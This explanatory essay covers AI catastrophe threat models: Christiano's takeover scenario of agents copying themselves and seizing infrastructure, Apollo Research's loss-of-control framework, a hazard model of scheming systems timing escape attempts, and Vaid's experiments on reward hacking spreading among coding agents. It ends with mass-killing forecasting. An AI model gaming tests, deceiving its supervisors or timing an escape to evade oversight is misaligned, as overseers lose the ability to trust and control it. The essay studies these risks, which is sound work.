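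Studies disagree about the size of that help. Chin's 2025 review cites one that found little support for the claim that public language models significantly raise the risk of biological attack, and another that found recent models could give motivated attackers significant guidance. Models have improved a great deal since then, so neither finding is strong evidence about current ones. Chin's historical example is the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and infected 17 others. The person responsible had expert knowledge and sophisticated equipment, and AI might make these easier for others to acquire. But anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so the case shows how an attacker might work but not how a pandemic would unfold.

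Developers can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon before anyone tries, but these tests cannot show whether anyone intends to. The damage would also depend on slower factors, such as how quickly health services detected the disease and whether they had spare capacity. This makes misuse the mechanism in which the condition of society matters most after the trigger.

### Christiano's warning

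In November 2026 Paul Christiano gave the most prominent recent warning of a sudden takeover. He helped invent the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, later led AI safety work for the US government, and had just joined the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world as people do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen fighting the US military.

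Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, and hoped that governments would slow it down. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current course. These numbers are roughly consistent, since even odds over three years would mean about 21% a year if the risk were constant. They are still one person's judgement, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against.

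Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that the board member first pointed to the speed of progress, citing hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month. The board member also argues that training rewards models for high scores, which is different from helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. He thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

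Christiano also worries that companies could not safely slow down once they saw a problem. Unsophisticated intruders had recently broken into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic and had enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. If a company paused after building something dangerous, a rival could steal the methods and carry on. He wants the companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he expects to take at least months, and possibly six to 12 months. He admits that few people share this view.

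*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the scenario that Christiano gave Patel, in which rogue AI agents take control of the company that built them and copy themselves to outside machines. Billions of copies then seize internet infrastructure and overthrow the US government.

Much of this argument concerns structural conditions, including poor security, competition and weak oversight, but only in a handful of companies and the bodies that supervise them. Christiano's scenario would not require mass unemployment, widespread disinformation or a loss of trust in elections, and it could begin while the rest of society looked healthy.

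### Does slow adoption leave time?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through society. The spread depends on how fast people and organisations can change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, because their owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. Hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous adopt new technology even more slowly. On their account, even a sudden jump in capability would affect the world gradually, and people would have time to adapt.

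Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to takeover. They argue that a capable system has power only if it has access to money, machines or authority, and that organisations normally require a technology to work well on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. A system that badly misunderstood its goals would therefore usually fail early, on tasks where failure does little harm.

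Some of the evidence from 2026 supports Narayanan and Kapoor. METR's figures cover well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how they relate to more complex work. Patel also asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this sort of gap between capability and use.

Capabilities have nevertheless grown faster than before. Epoch AI, a research group, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, compared with a steady trend from 2023 onwards. The gains seem to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering and have improved about two to three times as fast as other models.

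AI companies have also adopted AI very quickly, and their adoption matters most for self-accelerating research. The eightfold rise in merged code that METR cites took place at a company that builds its own tools and can change how it works without waiting for hospitals, factories or regulators. An AI system could become extremely capable inside such a company before most of the economy had adopted its predecessor.

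A trial period would not reliably catch an AI system that was waiting to act, because passing the trial would be part of its plan. One person with a pathogen could also cause a catastrophe without millions of others adopting the same tool.

The objection that adoption will be slow is stronger against the later stages of a takeover. An escaped system would need people, factories or weapons to turn control of computers into control of territory, and slow adoption would leave fewer automated machines for it to seize. The least supported part of Christiano's scenario is the step from the internet to overthrowing a government. Slow adoption could make a takeover harder to complete, but might not give people much warning that one had begun.

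### Where a warning could come from

If a catastrophe can begin inside one company, employment, wages and trust in government might all look normal on the day it starts, because AI affects them only after many people have used it for some time. A government that tracked only these measures could follow gradual disempowerment fairly well and still miss a takeover.

Any early warning of a takeover would have to come from the AI systems and the companies that run them. Useful measurements would include how much AI speeds up research, whether agents deceive the people who supervise them, and whether a model could help design a pathogen. Police might also discover someone planning a pathogen attack.

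At present the companies hold most of this information, and Anthropic's redactions show how little of it the public may see. A scheming system could also behave differently if it recognised that it was being tested. Christiano doubts that the people responsible for assessing and governing AI could yet notice a problem in time.

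## The view that catastrophe needs both vulnerability and a catalyst

A third group of researchers treats slow erosion and sudden events as two parts of one process. Wide use of AI first makes a company or a society vulnerable, and then a particular event sets off the harm. For example, an AI agent that runs a power grid does no damage as long as it works properly, but catastrophe becomes likely if it goes wrong. The same failure in an agent that can only edit a spreadsheet would be a nuisance.

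### Apollo Research's state of vulnerability

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2025) develops a detailed model of this kind for loss of control. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and drew out 12 concrete scenarios, which they compared by how much harm each would do and how hard it would be to stop. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and containing it is difficult and may be very costly. "Strict" loss of control ends in human extinction. The model covers bounded and strict loss of control but leaves out gradual disempowerment, which Stix and colleagues considered too uncertain to include.

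Researchers disagree about which capabilities an AI system would need to cause loss of control, and at what level those capabilities become dangerous. Stix and colleagues therefore concentrate on what people let a system do. Its deployment context is the task it performs and where it performs it. A system that transcribes old documents for an army carries much less risk than one that helps the same army choose targets. Its affordances are its means of affecting the world, such as internet access or the ability to run code. Its permissions are the actions it is authorized to take with those means. For example, an agent might be allowed to read posts on a social media site but not to publish any.

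A state of vulnerability begins when a sufficiently capable AI system has, or could obtain by itself, enough access to cause loss of control if a single thing goes wrong. People can create this state by deliberately granting a system wide permissions, because these make it more useful and because competitors are granting them too. Stix and colleagues expect commercial and military competition to make this hard to avoid. An AI system could also create the state itself by exploiting security flaws to gain access nobody meant it to have.

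The catalyst is a malfunction, which can take two forms. Misalignment means that the system pursues goals its developers did not intend. A pure malfunction is any other fault that makes the system stop working as intended. Users of the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 found one when they asked about the rare string "SolidGoldMagikarp" and got an explanation of the word "distribute". The answer was harmless in a chatbot, but even if misalignment were solved, an equally unforeseen fault could do great damage in a system that controlled a power grid.

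The model does not cover every AI catastrophe. Stix and colleagues consider misuse only as a possible source of malfunctions, so the model omits cases where someone uses a properly working system to design a pathogen. They also treat misalignment as an event, although a system could have the wrong goals for years before acting on them. In its 2026 threat map for AI research, Apollo Research lists misalignment and a tendency to scheme among the conditions present from the start. This classification fits a scheming system better, because it treats the system's hidden goal as a structural condition rather than the trigger.

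A society in a state of vulnerability may go a long time without losing control. Stix and colleagues call this suspended loss of control, and point out that people may not know whether their safeguards are working or the wrong circumstances have not yet arisen. The risk changes whenever developers improve a system or give it new permissions, so "every deployment is a roll of the dice". Stix and colleagues advise avoiding or delaying the state of vulnerability and, if that fails, keeping loss of control suspended through testing, monitoring, limits on what systems can do and emergency plans.

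### Stresses, triggers and crises

The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre that studies how global crises affect each other, has a similar model for crises of all kinds. *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis* (Lawrence, Shipman and Homer-Dixon, 2024) describes stresses that build up over years or decades and make a system less able to recover from shocks, and trigger events that last between seconds and weeks. A crisis begins when a trigger pushes a stressed system out of its normal range of behaviour and seriously harms people.

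They picture the system as a ball in a valley. Small shocks push the ball up the side, and it rolls back down. Stresses slowly make the valley shallower, until a push that would once have had little effect sends the ball over the edge. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis relies on the same mechanism.

Lawrence, Shipman and Collins (2025), in *Global Systemic Stresses*, apply the model to Covid. The trigger was the virus's jump to humans and its rapid spread. The outbreak became a global crisis because people and animals were in closer contact than before, air travel carried the virus quickly, and many health services were already in poor condition. Health systems later went back to working roughly as they had before, but staff were more exhausted and there was more misinformation about vaccines. A society can therefore survive one trigger and be more vulnerable to the next.

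Lawrence and colleagues warn against "trigger fixation", the habit of blaming a crisis on its most visible cause. During Canada's record 2023 wildfire season, several politicians blamed lightning and unattended campfires and would not discuss the conditions that had made the fires so destructive. The institute prefers to track stresses because triggers are common and hard to predict, and one trigger or another will almost inevitably arrive while the stresses keep growing.

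AI is the last of 14 stresses on the Cascade Institute's 2025 list. Lawrence and colleagues expect it to affect six of the nine global systems they study, as many as climate change does. AI makes infrastructure harder to understand and easier to attack, displaces workers, adds to military rivalry, spreads misinformation, and uses large amounts of electricity and water. An earlier list by the institute also mentioned misaligned AI and "normal accidents", failures that complex, tightly connected systems produce in ordinary operation.

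Classifying AI only as a stress is too simple, since a misaligned agent or an AI-assisted cyberattack could also be the trigger. The model also fits very large shocks poorly. Lawrence and colleagues argue that events become triggers only because stresses have already weakened the system, but a sufficiently deadly engineered virus could overwhelm a healthy society. A weakened society is therefore not necessary for catastrophe in every threat model, and it is more useful to ask how much weakness raises the chance that a given shock becomes catastrophic.

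### A shock in a heavily automated world

Paul Christiano described a catastrophe with both a vulnerability and a catalyst before his 2026 warning. In the second half of *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay on the forum LessWrong, training accidentally produces some AI systems that seek influence. They behave well at first because being useful gains them the most influence. Meanwhile, people automate so much that they could no longer recover if many systems failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes a few systems to fail, and these failures set off others. Systems that had been cooperating now have more to gain by taking control, and military leaders may find that their orders have no effect.

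The shock in this story could be unrelated to AI, such as a flood or a border war. It would start the collapse only because automation had already removed people's ability to recover. In the discussion below the essay, Christiano added that he expected failure soon after it becomes possible, well before an army of robots could defeat a united humanity. He regarded unity and stability as a stopgap. Preventing wars would postpone the failure, but the automated systems would still be in place when the next shock came.

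Carl Shulman, another researcher in the same discussion, doubted that such a halfway state could last. He argued that people who still had fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build more trustworthy AI and repair earlier damage, while people who had lost the power to reverse things would soon lose nearly everything. If he is right, the vulnerable state would be brief. Wei Dai, another participant, objected that no single story could account for most of the risk. Christiano thought in 2019 that people would most likely align AI well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

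### How the two parts combine

A simple formula shows how triggers and structural conditions each contribute to the risk. Let *r* be the number of triggers expected in a year and *q* the chance that any one of them becomes a catastrophe. If triggers arrive at random and independently of each other, catastrophes have a hazard rate of *r* × *q* per year. (A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet.) The chance of getting through one year safely is exp(−*rq*). Multiplying the chances for several years adds up the exponents, so the probability of at least one catastrophe is

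*P* = 1 − exp(−Σ *rq*),

where Σ means the sum over all the years. Structural conditions mostly affect *q*. Wider permissions, weaker oversight and poorer emergency plans all make it more likely that a given failure will get out of hand.

In an invented example, four triggers occur in an average year, and *q* rises from 0.1% to 2% over five years as people hand more work to AI.

| Year | Triggers per year (*r*) | Chance that each becomes a catastrophe (*q*) | Hazard for the year (*r* × *q*) | Chance of catastrophe by the end of the year |
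|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 4 | 0.5% | 2% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 4 | 1% | 4% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 4 | 2% | 8% | 14.1% |

The total risk is about 14%, and more than half of it comes from the final year. Around eight triggers would pass harmlessly in the first two years, which could easily persuade people that such events were safe. By the fifth year, such an event would be ten times as dangerous as in the second.

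Halving the number of triggers in every year lowers the total risk to about 7%. Keeping *q* at 0.2% from the second year onwards lowers it to about 3.5%, without reducing the number of triggers. But if people don't stop the rise until the fourth year, when *q* has already reached 1%, the total is still about 11%.

In the example, acting on structural conditions does more because *q* rises twentyfold while *r* stays constant. If *q* stayed constant and the number of triggers grew, reducing triggers would do more. Halving either *q* or *r* throughout always has the same effect. Nobody has reliable values of *r* or *q* for AI, and Stix and colleagues do not estimate how likely loss of control is.

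*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models the opposite pattern, in which the danger from each actor stays constant and the number of actors grows. It multiplies the number of people or groups able to use a civilisation-ending technology by the chance that each will use it. In one version of the model, a civilisation with a constant number of actors has an even chance of surviving 600 years. If the number of actors grows by 1% a year, that period falls to about 190 years.

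### Does lasting vulnerability always end in loss of control?

Stix and colleagues think it implausible that a society could remain in a state of vulnerability and never lose control. They argue that this would require its AI systems to work without misalignment or serious malfunction throughout their service lives, a standard no complex technology has met. Since the chance of a malfunction is never zero, one would eventually occur at a bad moment.

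This conclusion follows if the yearly hazard stays above some fixed level. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of at least one loss of control is about 39% over 50 years and 63% over a century, and it approaches 100% over time. At 10% a year, the chance would pass 50% in seven years.

A hazard that never reaches zero can still leave a good chance of permanent safety if it falls fast enough. Suppose it starts at 1% a year and halves every year. The yearly hazards of 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on never add up to more than 2%, so the chance of ever losing control is about 2%. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) describes such a series as equivalent to two years at the starting level of risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives the general condition that long-term survival is possible only if the total hazard over all future time is finite.

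A slower decline in the hazard may not be enough to prevent eventual loss of control. If the hazard is 1% in the first year, 1/2 of 1% in the second, 1/3 of 1% in the third and so on, the total grows without limit, so loss of control is certain eventually. Yet the chance that it happens in the first 50 years is only about 4%. For decisions made in this century, the size of the hazard matters more than whether loss of control is certain eventually.

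Stix and colleagues therefore overlook a possibility between perfect systems and eventual loss of control. Malfunctions could continue while safeguards improved so quickly that each new malfunction was much less likely to do serious damage than the last. In a sense, Stix and colleagues recommend this when they advise keeping loss of control suspended. Their claim also covers bounded loss of control, which people might survive and repair, so even if the claim is correct, it does not imply that extinction is inevitable.

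The hazard has to keep falling, though, because even a small yearly hazard adds up. In the five-year example, keeping *q* at 0.2% left a hazard of 0.8% a year. If that continued for 50 years, the chance of catastrophe would be about 33%.

Backups might achieve this. Eubanks imagines someone who adds one copy of important data every year and replaces any that fail. The data could survive forever, as long as the copies fail independently. But if every year carries the same risk of an event that destroys all the copies together, such as a comet strike, the data is certain to be lost eventually. Layers of AI safeguards have the same weakness. An AI system that can tell when people are watching it might defeat tests, monitoring and staged release all at once.

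Economists disagree about whether the hazard would fall without special effort. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety, so the risk could rise as dangerous technologies appear and then fall as people grow wealthier. In a newer version of the paper (2025), they conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero, because stopping growth would leave existing dangers in place. However, speeding up one dangerous technology alone could still raise the total risk. They also acknowledge a criticism from the philosopher David Thorstad, who thinks writers have mostly asserted, without a strong defence, that the present is unusually dangerous and that a safer period will follow.

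*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a model in which AI-driven economic growth keeps raising the hazard. In that model, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the hazard, and extinction is eventually certain. The competitive pressure that Stix and colleagues describe suggests that the hazard from AI will rise in the near term. Whether it later falls depends on whether developers fix weaknesses faster than they grant new permissions.

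### Triggers that depend on conditions

The formula is easiest to use when triggers are independent of the state of society, but the two are often connected. Lawrence and colleagues give the example of greenhouse gases, which weaken an ecosystem and also cause the extreme weather that pushes it into crisis. A stress in one system can also produce a trigger in another. For example, a warmer climate pushes wild animals into closer contact with people, which makes a pandemic from a new virus more likely.

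AI agents could have this double effect. A company that uses more agents will usually see more malfunctions, and people will be able to take back fewer tasks when something breaks. If *r* and *q* both double, the hazard quadruples. Limiting deployment could therefore reduce both, and treating them as separate would understate the benefit.

The connection between vulnerability and trigger is strongest if the trigger is a decision by a scheming system that waits for a good moment. Suppose an attempt to escape human control has a 0.1% chance of success during 50 weeks of the year, and a 10% chance during the other two, when there is a war or a huge cyberattack. Four malfunctions at random times would carry a total risk of about 1.9% a year. A system that made a single attempt, in one of the two bad weeks, would have a 10% chance of success, which is about five times the risk from a quarter as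 many triggers.

A strategic AI system would act when people are most vulnerable, so the danger depends on how vulnerable they are at that moment rather than on average. Reducing ordinary software faults would hardly affect this danger. Keeping enough trained staff and independent equipment to get through a war or a blackout would help much more, because it would lower the system's best chance of success.

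A run of quiet years would also be weaker evidence of safety if the system were strategic. Many harmless incidents are evidence that *q* is low when malfunctions are random, but a strategic system might make no attempts until its chance of success was high enough for it to be willing to act. The hazard could then jump from almost nothing to a high level in a short time, which fits Christiano's expectation that failure would come soon after it became possible.

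Keeping that chance of success low might prevent an attempt indefinitely, but the system would still have its motive. It might also try to improve its chances, for example by collecting computer access in the way Stix and colleagues describe. A system that expected its developers to replace it might act early, despite worse odds. An early attempt would be easier to defeat and would warn people about the problem.

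### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

Researchers cannot test these ideas on a real loss of control, but they can study smaller failures. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 AI agents from six leading models. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The agents received programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Their instructions were not to cheat, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway, for instance by returning the wrong answer for that input.

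Some agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submitted code. An automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, one of which was faulty. In this small setting, the first cheat in the record is the trigger. The structural conditions include the flawed check, the shared record and the model's tendency to cheat.

Vaid varied these parts separately in experiments on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Luna. The results below come from three of those experiments, so comparisons between cells are approximate.

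| | No cheat in the record | A teammate's cheat in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Agents not told that passing code is accepted | 6% cheated (4 of 68) | 64% cheated (54 of 84) |
| Agents told that passing code is accepted | 44% cheated (30 of 68) | 96% cheated (81 of 84) |

In the bottom-right cell, the record also labelled the cheat as accepted. Cheating was most common with both the example and the acceptance rule, but either one alone raised it considerably. The acceptance rule led to first cheats even when there was no example to copy. In the formula's terms, a bad condition increased both the number of triggers and the chance that each would spread.

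The model's own tendencies mattered most. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same kind of accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. On these tasks, the trigger had no effect on a model without the weakness. Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model more likely to copy cheats than an OpenAI model, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

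Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, none of it labelled as accepted. One agent in each network cheated in every round on Vaid's instructions. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

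The cheating stopped when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents who had seen an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% of agents who started with an empty record. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Cheating on a coding test is at most a deviation on Apollo Research's scale, since people could still stop the agents at any time.

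Rejecting a cheat did not stop it from influencing other agents. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated too. Warnings worked much better before a cheat was accepted. After an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record called it accepted. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the other agents before the code is accepted.

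## How much triggers improve a forecast

If a catastrophe needs both a vulnerable system and a trigger, forecasters who already know which systems are vulnerable should make better forecasts if they also watch for triggers. The size of the improvement depends on how often a given event comes before a catastrophe, compared with how often it happens in equally dangerous situations where no catastrophe follows. Researchers have estimated both frequencies for mass killings, although from very few cases.

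### The record of structural forecasts

Since 2014 the US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College have ranked countries each year by their risk of a new mass killing. Their Early Warning Project counts a mass killing when armed groups deliberately kill at least 1,000 civilians in their own country within a year because they belong to a particular group. *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* lists the inputs to the project's 2025–26 forecast. Most of them change slowly, including population, infant mortality, censorship and past mass killings. The forecast also uses coup attempts, but it counts any from the past five years, so this input changes slowly even though coups are sudden.

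India is fourth of 168 countries in the 2025–26 ranking of mass-killing risk, behind Myanmar, Chad and Sudan. The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities* reports that India had an estimated 7.5% chance of a new mass killing before the end of 2026, so even a country ranked this high would probably avoid one. According to the Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024), a new mass killing begins in about 1.4% of countries each year. A model that always predicted "no" would therefore be right about 99% of the time.

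The Early Warning Project's *Accuracy of Our Forecasting Model* applies the project's 2020 model to earlier years. Of 33 mass killings since 1994, 21 began in countries that the model placed among the 30 at highest risk. In three of the other 12 cases, the model could not make a forecast because data were missing. Treating every country with a risk of at least 4% as high-risk would have caught 71% of the mass killings, with about 20 false alarms for each one. No threshold produced more correct alarms than false ones.

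A country with a 10% risk should avoid a new mass killing nine times out of ten, so most of these false alarms are not errors in the ordinary sense. But a country typically stays at high risk in the model for about five years, and the estimates are little help in choosing which of those years to prepare for. In Sierra Leone the estimated risk stayed above 10% from 1994 to 2003, and no new mass killing began. The Early Warning Project moved from one-year to two-year forecasts partly because exact timing is hard to predict, according to its *Countries at Risk for Mass Killings 2018–19*.

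Other models have a similar problem. *Forecasting the onset of genocide and politicide* (Goldsmith, Butcher and colleagues, 2013) produced annual forecasts for 1988 to 2003 using a model trained on earlier years. According to *Genocide Forecasting* (2016), a set of slides published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the model correctly flagged 10 of the 11 genocides and politicides, missing only Kosovo in 1998. It also raised 432 false alarms, or 43 for every success. The model included some possible triggers, namely recent assassinations and approaching elections. The slides do not compare it with a version that leaves them out, so including them may have helped, but it clearly did not solve the problem of false alarms.

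These figures come from applying a model to years that had already passed. Goldsmith and Butcher (2017) ran a rarer test, checking forecasts for 2011 to 2015 that the Atrocity Forecasting Project had made in advance. They found true-positive rates of only 33% to 50% and true-negative rates of around 90%.

It is less clear how many cases structural models miss than how many false alarms they raise. Goldsmith and colleagues' model missed one of 11 cases, while the Early Warning Project's top-30 list missed about a third. Both flagged roughly a fifth of countries in a typical year, so the length of the list does not explain the gap. They forecast different kinds of violence over different periods, and 11 cases are too few to estimate a miss rate precisely.

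### Whether and when

Hazlett found in *New Lessons Learned* that the conditions that predict whether a crisis will lead to genocide do not always predict when. Autocracy, for instance, was a strong sign that genocide would occur at some point in a crisis, but it did not help predict whether genocide would begin in the following year. An exclusionary ideology helped predict both.

Crises that began with a war were more likely to include a genocide eventually, but any single year of war was less likely to be followed by one than other crisis years were. This is because wars last a long time, which spreads their risk over more years. Country-years with a war fell on average 12 years into a crisis, compared with about three months for those without.

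The same distinction affects the base rate. In Harff's data, 28% of crises led to genocide, but Hazlett calculated that genocide began after fewer than 3.5% of individual crisis years. Anyone who read Harff's probabilities as forecasts for the next year would expect about eight times as many genocides as actually occur.

Hazlett built one model for each question. The model for whole crises identified 91% of the genocides, and 67% of its alarms were correct. On cases not used to fit the model, the figures were 76% and 62%. The next-year model identified only 56% of genocides, and 14 of its 67 alarms were correct. Many of the other 53 came a few years before a genocide. An alarm that comes years early can still help someone plan a long diplomatic effort, but it is a poor basis for sending peacekeepers.

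### Valentino's 32 mass killings

By the mid-2010s, members of the Political Instability Task Force, a research group that works for the US government, increasingly thought their structural models could not get much more accurate. In *Triggers for Mass Killing*, a study for the task force, Valentino (2016) tested whether sudden events could help narrow down when mass killings would start.

He examined all 32 state-led mass killings that began between 1990 and 2013. For each one, he checked whether any of ten types of event had occurred one, two or five years before it began. For comparison, he drew ten country-years at random from the 20 percent of countries with the highest structural risk scores, leaving out years just before or during a mass killing.

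Valentino recorded every event that met his definitions, whether or not it was related to the killing. He counts a protest in Moscow in August 1994 as an event before the mass killing in Chechnya that December, although nothing directly connects them. This makes the data less useful to historians but more useful to forecasters, who cannot know at the time which protest will matter.

The table gives the share of years with at least one event of each type.

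| Type of event | Year before the killing | One year earlier | Fifth year before | High-risk years without a killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New national leader | 44% | 16% | 9% | 20% |
| New opposition movement, or a major success for one | 53% | 41% | 19% | 10% |
| Incumbent loses national election | 19% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Protests, strikes or riots of at least 10,000 people | 53% | 34% | 28% | 40% |
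| Coup attempt or first major attack on the state | 50% | 25% | 6% | 10% |
| Opposition escalates an existing armed conflict | 16% | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Opposition gains military power | 16% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Opposition loses military power | 9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| International war begins | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| State loses an international war or ends one in stalemate | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every type of event was most common in the year before the killing. Valentino also judged which event was the main trigger in each case. Protests, coups or first attacks, new leaders and opposition successes accounted for more than 80% of cases. Election defeats were never the main trigger, because a more immediate event always followed. In Côte d'Ivoire, Laurent Gbagbo lost the presidential election of November 2010, but the killing came after mass protests against his refusal to leave office.

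Three cases had no trigger that met the criteria. In the Niger Delta in 1990 and in Zaire in 1993, the protests that sources blame for the killing were too small to qualify. The third case was Kosovo, which the model of Goldsmith and colleagues also missed. Rebel attacks on Serbian police seem to have set off the killing there in March 1998, but such attacks had been going on for two years. The journalist Tim Judah suspects that the real change came when a US envoy publicly called the rebels terrorists, which the Serbian government may have taken as permission to act. A forecaster counting coups and protests would not have recorded the envoy's remark.

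Most triggers were at least easy to see. Valentino checked 29 main triggers and found a news report from within a week of the event for all but two, in Nepal in 1995 and Darfur in 2003. He therefore recommended turning the yearly models into monthly ones by carrying forward the data on slow-changing conditions and updating the data on events.

A forecast updated monthly can change quickly. In late 2025, the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO, 2025) reported that its projection of deaths from fighting in Sudan in 2026 had more than doubled within a month. But that projection concerns a war already under way, and predicting a new mass killing is a different problem.

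### From frequencies to probabilities

Valentino's percentages show how often coups came before mass killings, but a forecaster needs the reverse, the chance of a mass killing after a coup. The likelihood ratio connects the two. It is the frequency of the event before killings divided by its frequency in comparable years without one. For coups and first attacks it is 50% divided by 10%, or 5. Bayes' rule then gives

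odds after the event = odds before the event × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a high-risk country has a 3% chance of a mass killing in the coming year. This illustrative figure is close to the average for countries on the Early Warning Project's top-30 list, where 21 mass killings began in roughly 780 country-years. A 3% chance means odds of 3 to 97, or about 0.031. After a coup or first attack, the odds rise to 0.155, a probability of about 13%.

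| Event | Likelihood ratio | Risk after the event | Risk if the year passes without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup attempt or first major attack | 5.0 | 13% | 1.7% |
| New or newly successful opposition movement | 5.3 | 14% | 1.6% |
| New national leader | 2.2 | 6% | 2.1% |
| Large protests | 1.3 | 4% | 2.4% |

Protests were among the most common main triggers, yet they hardly change the forecast, because high-risk countries have large protests so often anyway.

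A thousand such country-years would contain 30 mass killings. A coup or first attack would come before 15 of them and would also occur in 97 of the 970 country-years without a killing. An analyst who reacted only to coups and first attacks would have 112 cases to follow instead of a thousand, but would miss half of the killings and raise six or seven false alarms for each one caught. Even after a coup or first attack, a mass killing would remain unlikely in any one country.

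An analyst also cannot simply multiply the ratios when several events occur together. A successful coup brings in a new leader, so it appears under both headings in Valentino's data. Multiplying 5 by 2.2 would raise the 3% to about 25%, but part of that increase would come from counting the same event twice.

### How much depends on ten country-years

The 10% frequency of coups in the comparison years is based on one case out of ten. If the random draw had included two coups, the likelihood ratio would have been 2.5 and the risk after a coup about 7% instead of 13%. If it had included none, the ratio could not have been calculated. The 95% confidence interval for the true frequency runs from 0.3% to 45%. At the high end of that range, a coup would barely change the forecast, and at the low end it would make a mass killing very likely.

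Valentino acknowledged that ten years were probably too few for confident estimates. For new leaders and protests, the difference from the comparison years was small enough to be due to chance.

Earlier years from the same 32 countries offer a larger sample, but the estimate depends on which year is used for comparison. A coup or first attack happened in 25% of these countries in the year before the killing and in 6% of them in the fifth year before it. The estimated risk after a coup is about 6% using the first figure and about 20% using the second.

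The choice of comparison affects how useful the successes of opposition movements appear as a signal. They were five times as common before mass killings as in other high-risk years, which makes them the best signal by that comparison. In the countries where killings occurred, however, they were nearly as common one year earlier, at 41%. They may therefore help identify which country is in danger but be of little help in predicting the year.

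There are also possible biases in both directions. Historians are more likely to mention a minor protest if a massacre followed it, which would make protests look more predictive than they are. Valentino searched news reports from the time to reduce this bias. The opposite bias could arise because the task force's structural model uses coups, protests and armed conflicts to identify high-risk countries. The comparison years might therefore contain unusually many triggers, which would make coups look less informative than they are.

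The 13% figure is not a reliable estimate, but the direction of the result is still fairly convincing, because all ten types of event were more common in the year before a killing than in the year before that.

### Why the same event can have different effects

Straus studied triggers by reading the histories of 16 atrocities, from the Holocaust to Kenya's post-election violence of 2007–08. He chose cases from around the world that he already knew. Because all of them became atrocities, they can show which events come before mass violence but not how often the same events happen without mass violence following.

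In ten of the 16 cases, the violence rose sharply after a new threat to those in power, such as a rebel advance, an assassination or a coup attempt. In Indonesia in 1965, the army blamed a failed coup on the Communist party, and mass killing of suspected Communists followed. In three cases, the perpetrators had just captured territory whose inhabitants they saw as enemies, as the German army did when it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. The Kenyan violence began with a crackdown on protest. The violence in Gujarat, India, in 2002 began after Hindu pilgrims died in a train fire that local leaders blamed on Muslims. Straus did not assign Bosnia to any type. He found no case triggered by economic change, although the UN's list of triggers includes it.

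He also distinguishes three ways of reading a trigger's role, which have different implications for prevention:

- **Timing only.** Leaders have already planned the violence and use the event as an excuse. Preventing the event would delay the killing until another excuse came along.
- **Independent cause.** The event is so shocking that people respond with violence nobody had planned. Preventing the event would prevent the killing.
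- **An opening that leaders exploit.** The event changes what people fear or believe, and influential people then decide what to make of it. Outsiders could still prevent the killing after the event by putting pressure on those people.

Straus prefers the third reading for most of his cases, including Rwanda in 1994. A likelihood ratio cannot be used to tell which reading is correct. If coups come before half of all mass killings, they are equally useful to a forecaster whether they cause the killing or only provide an excuse for it.

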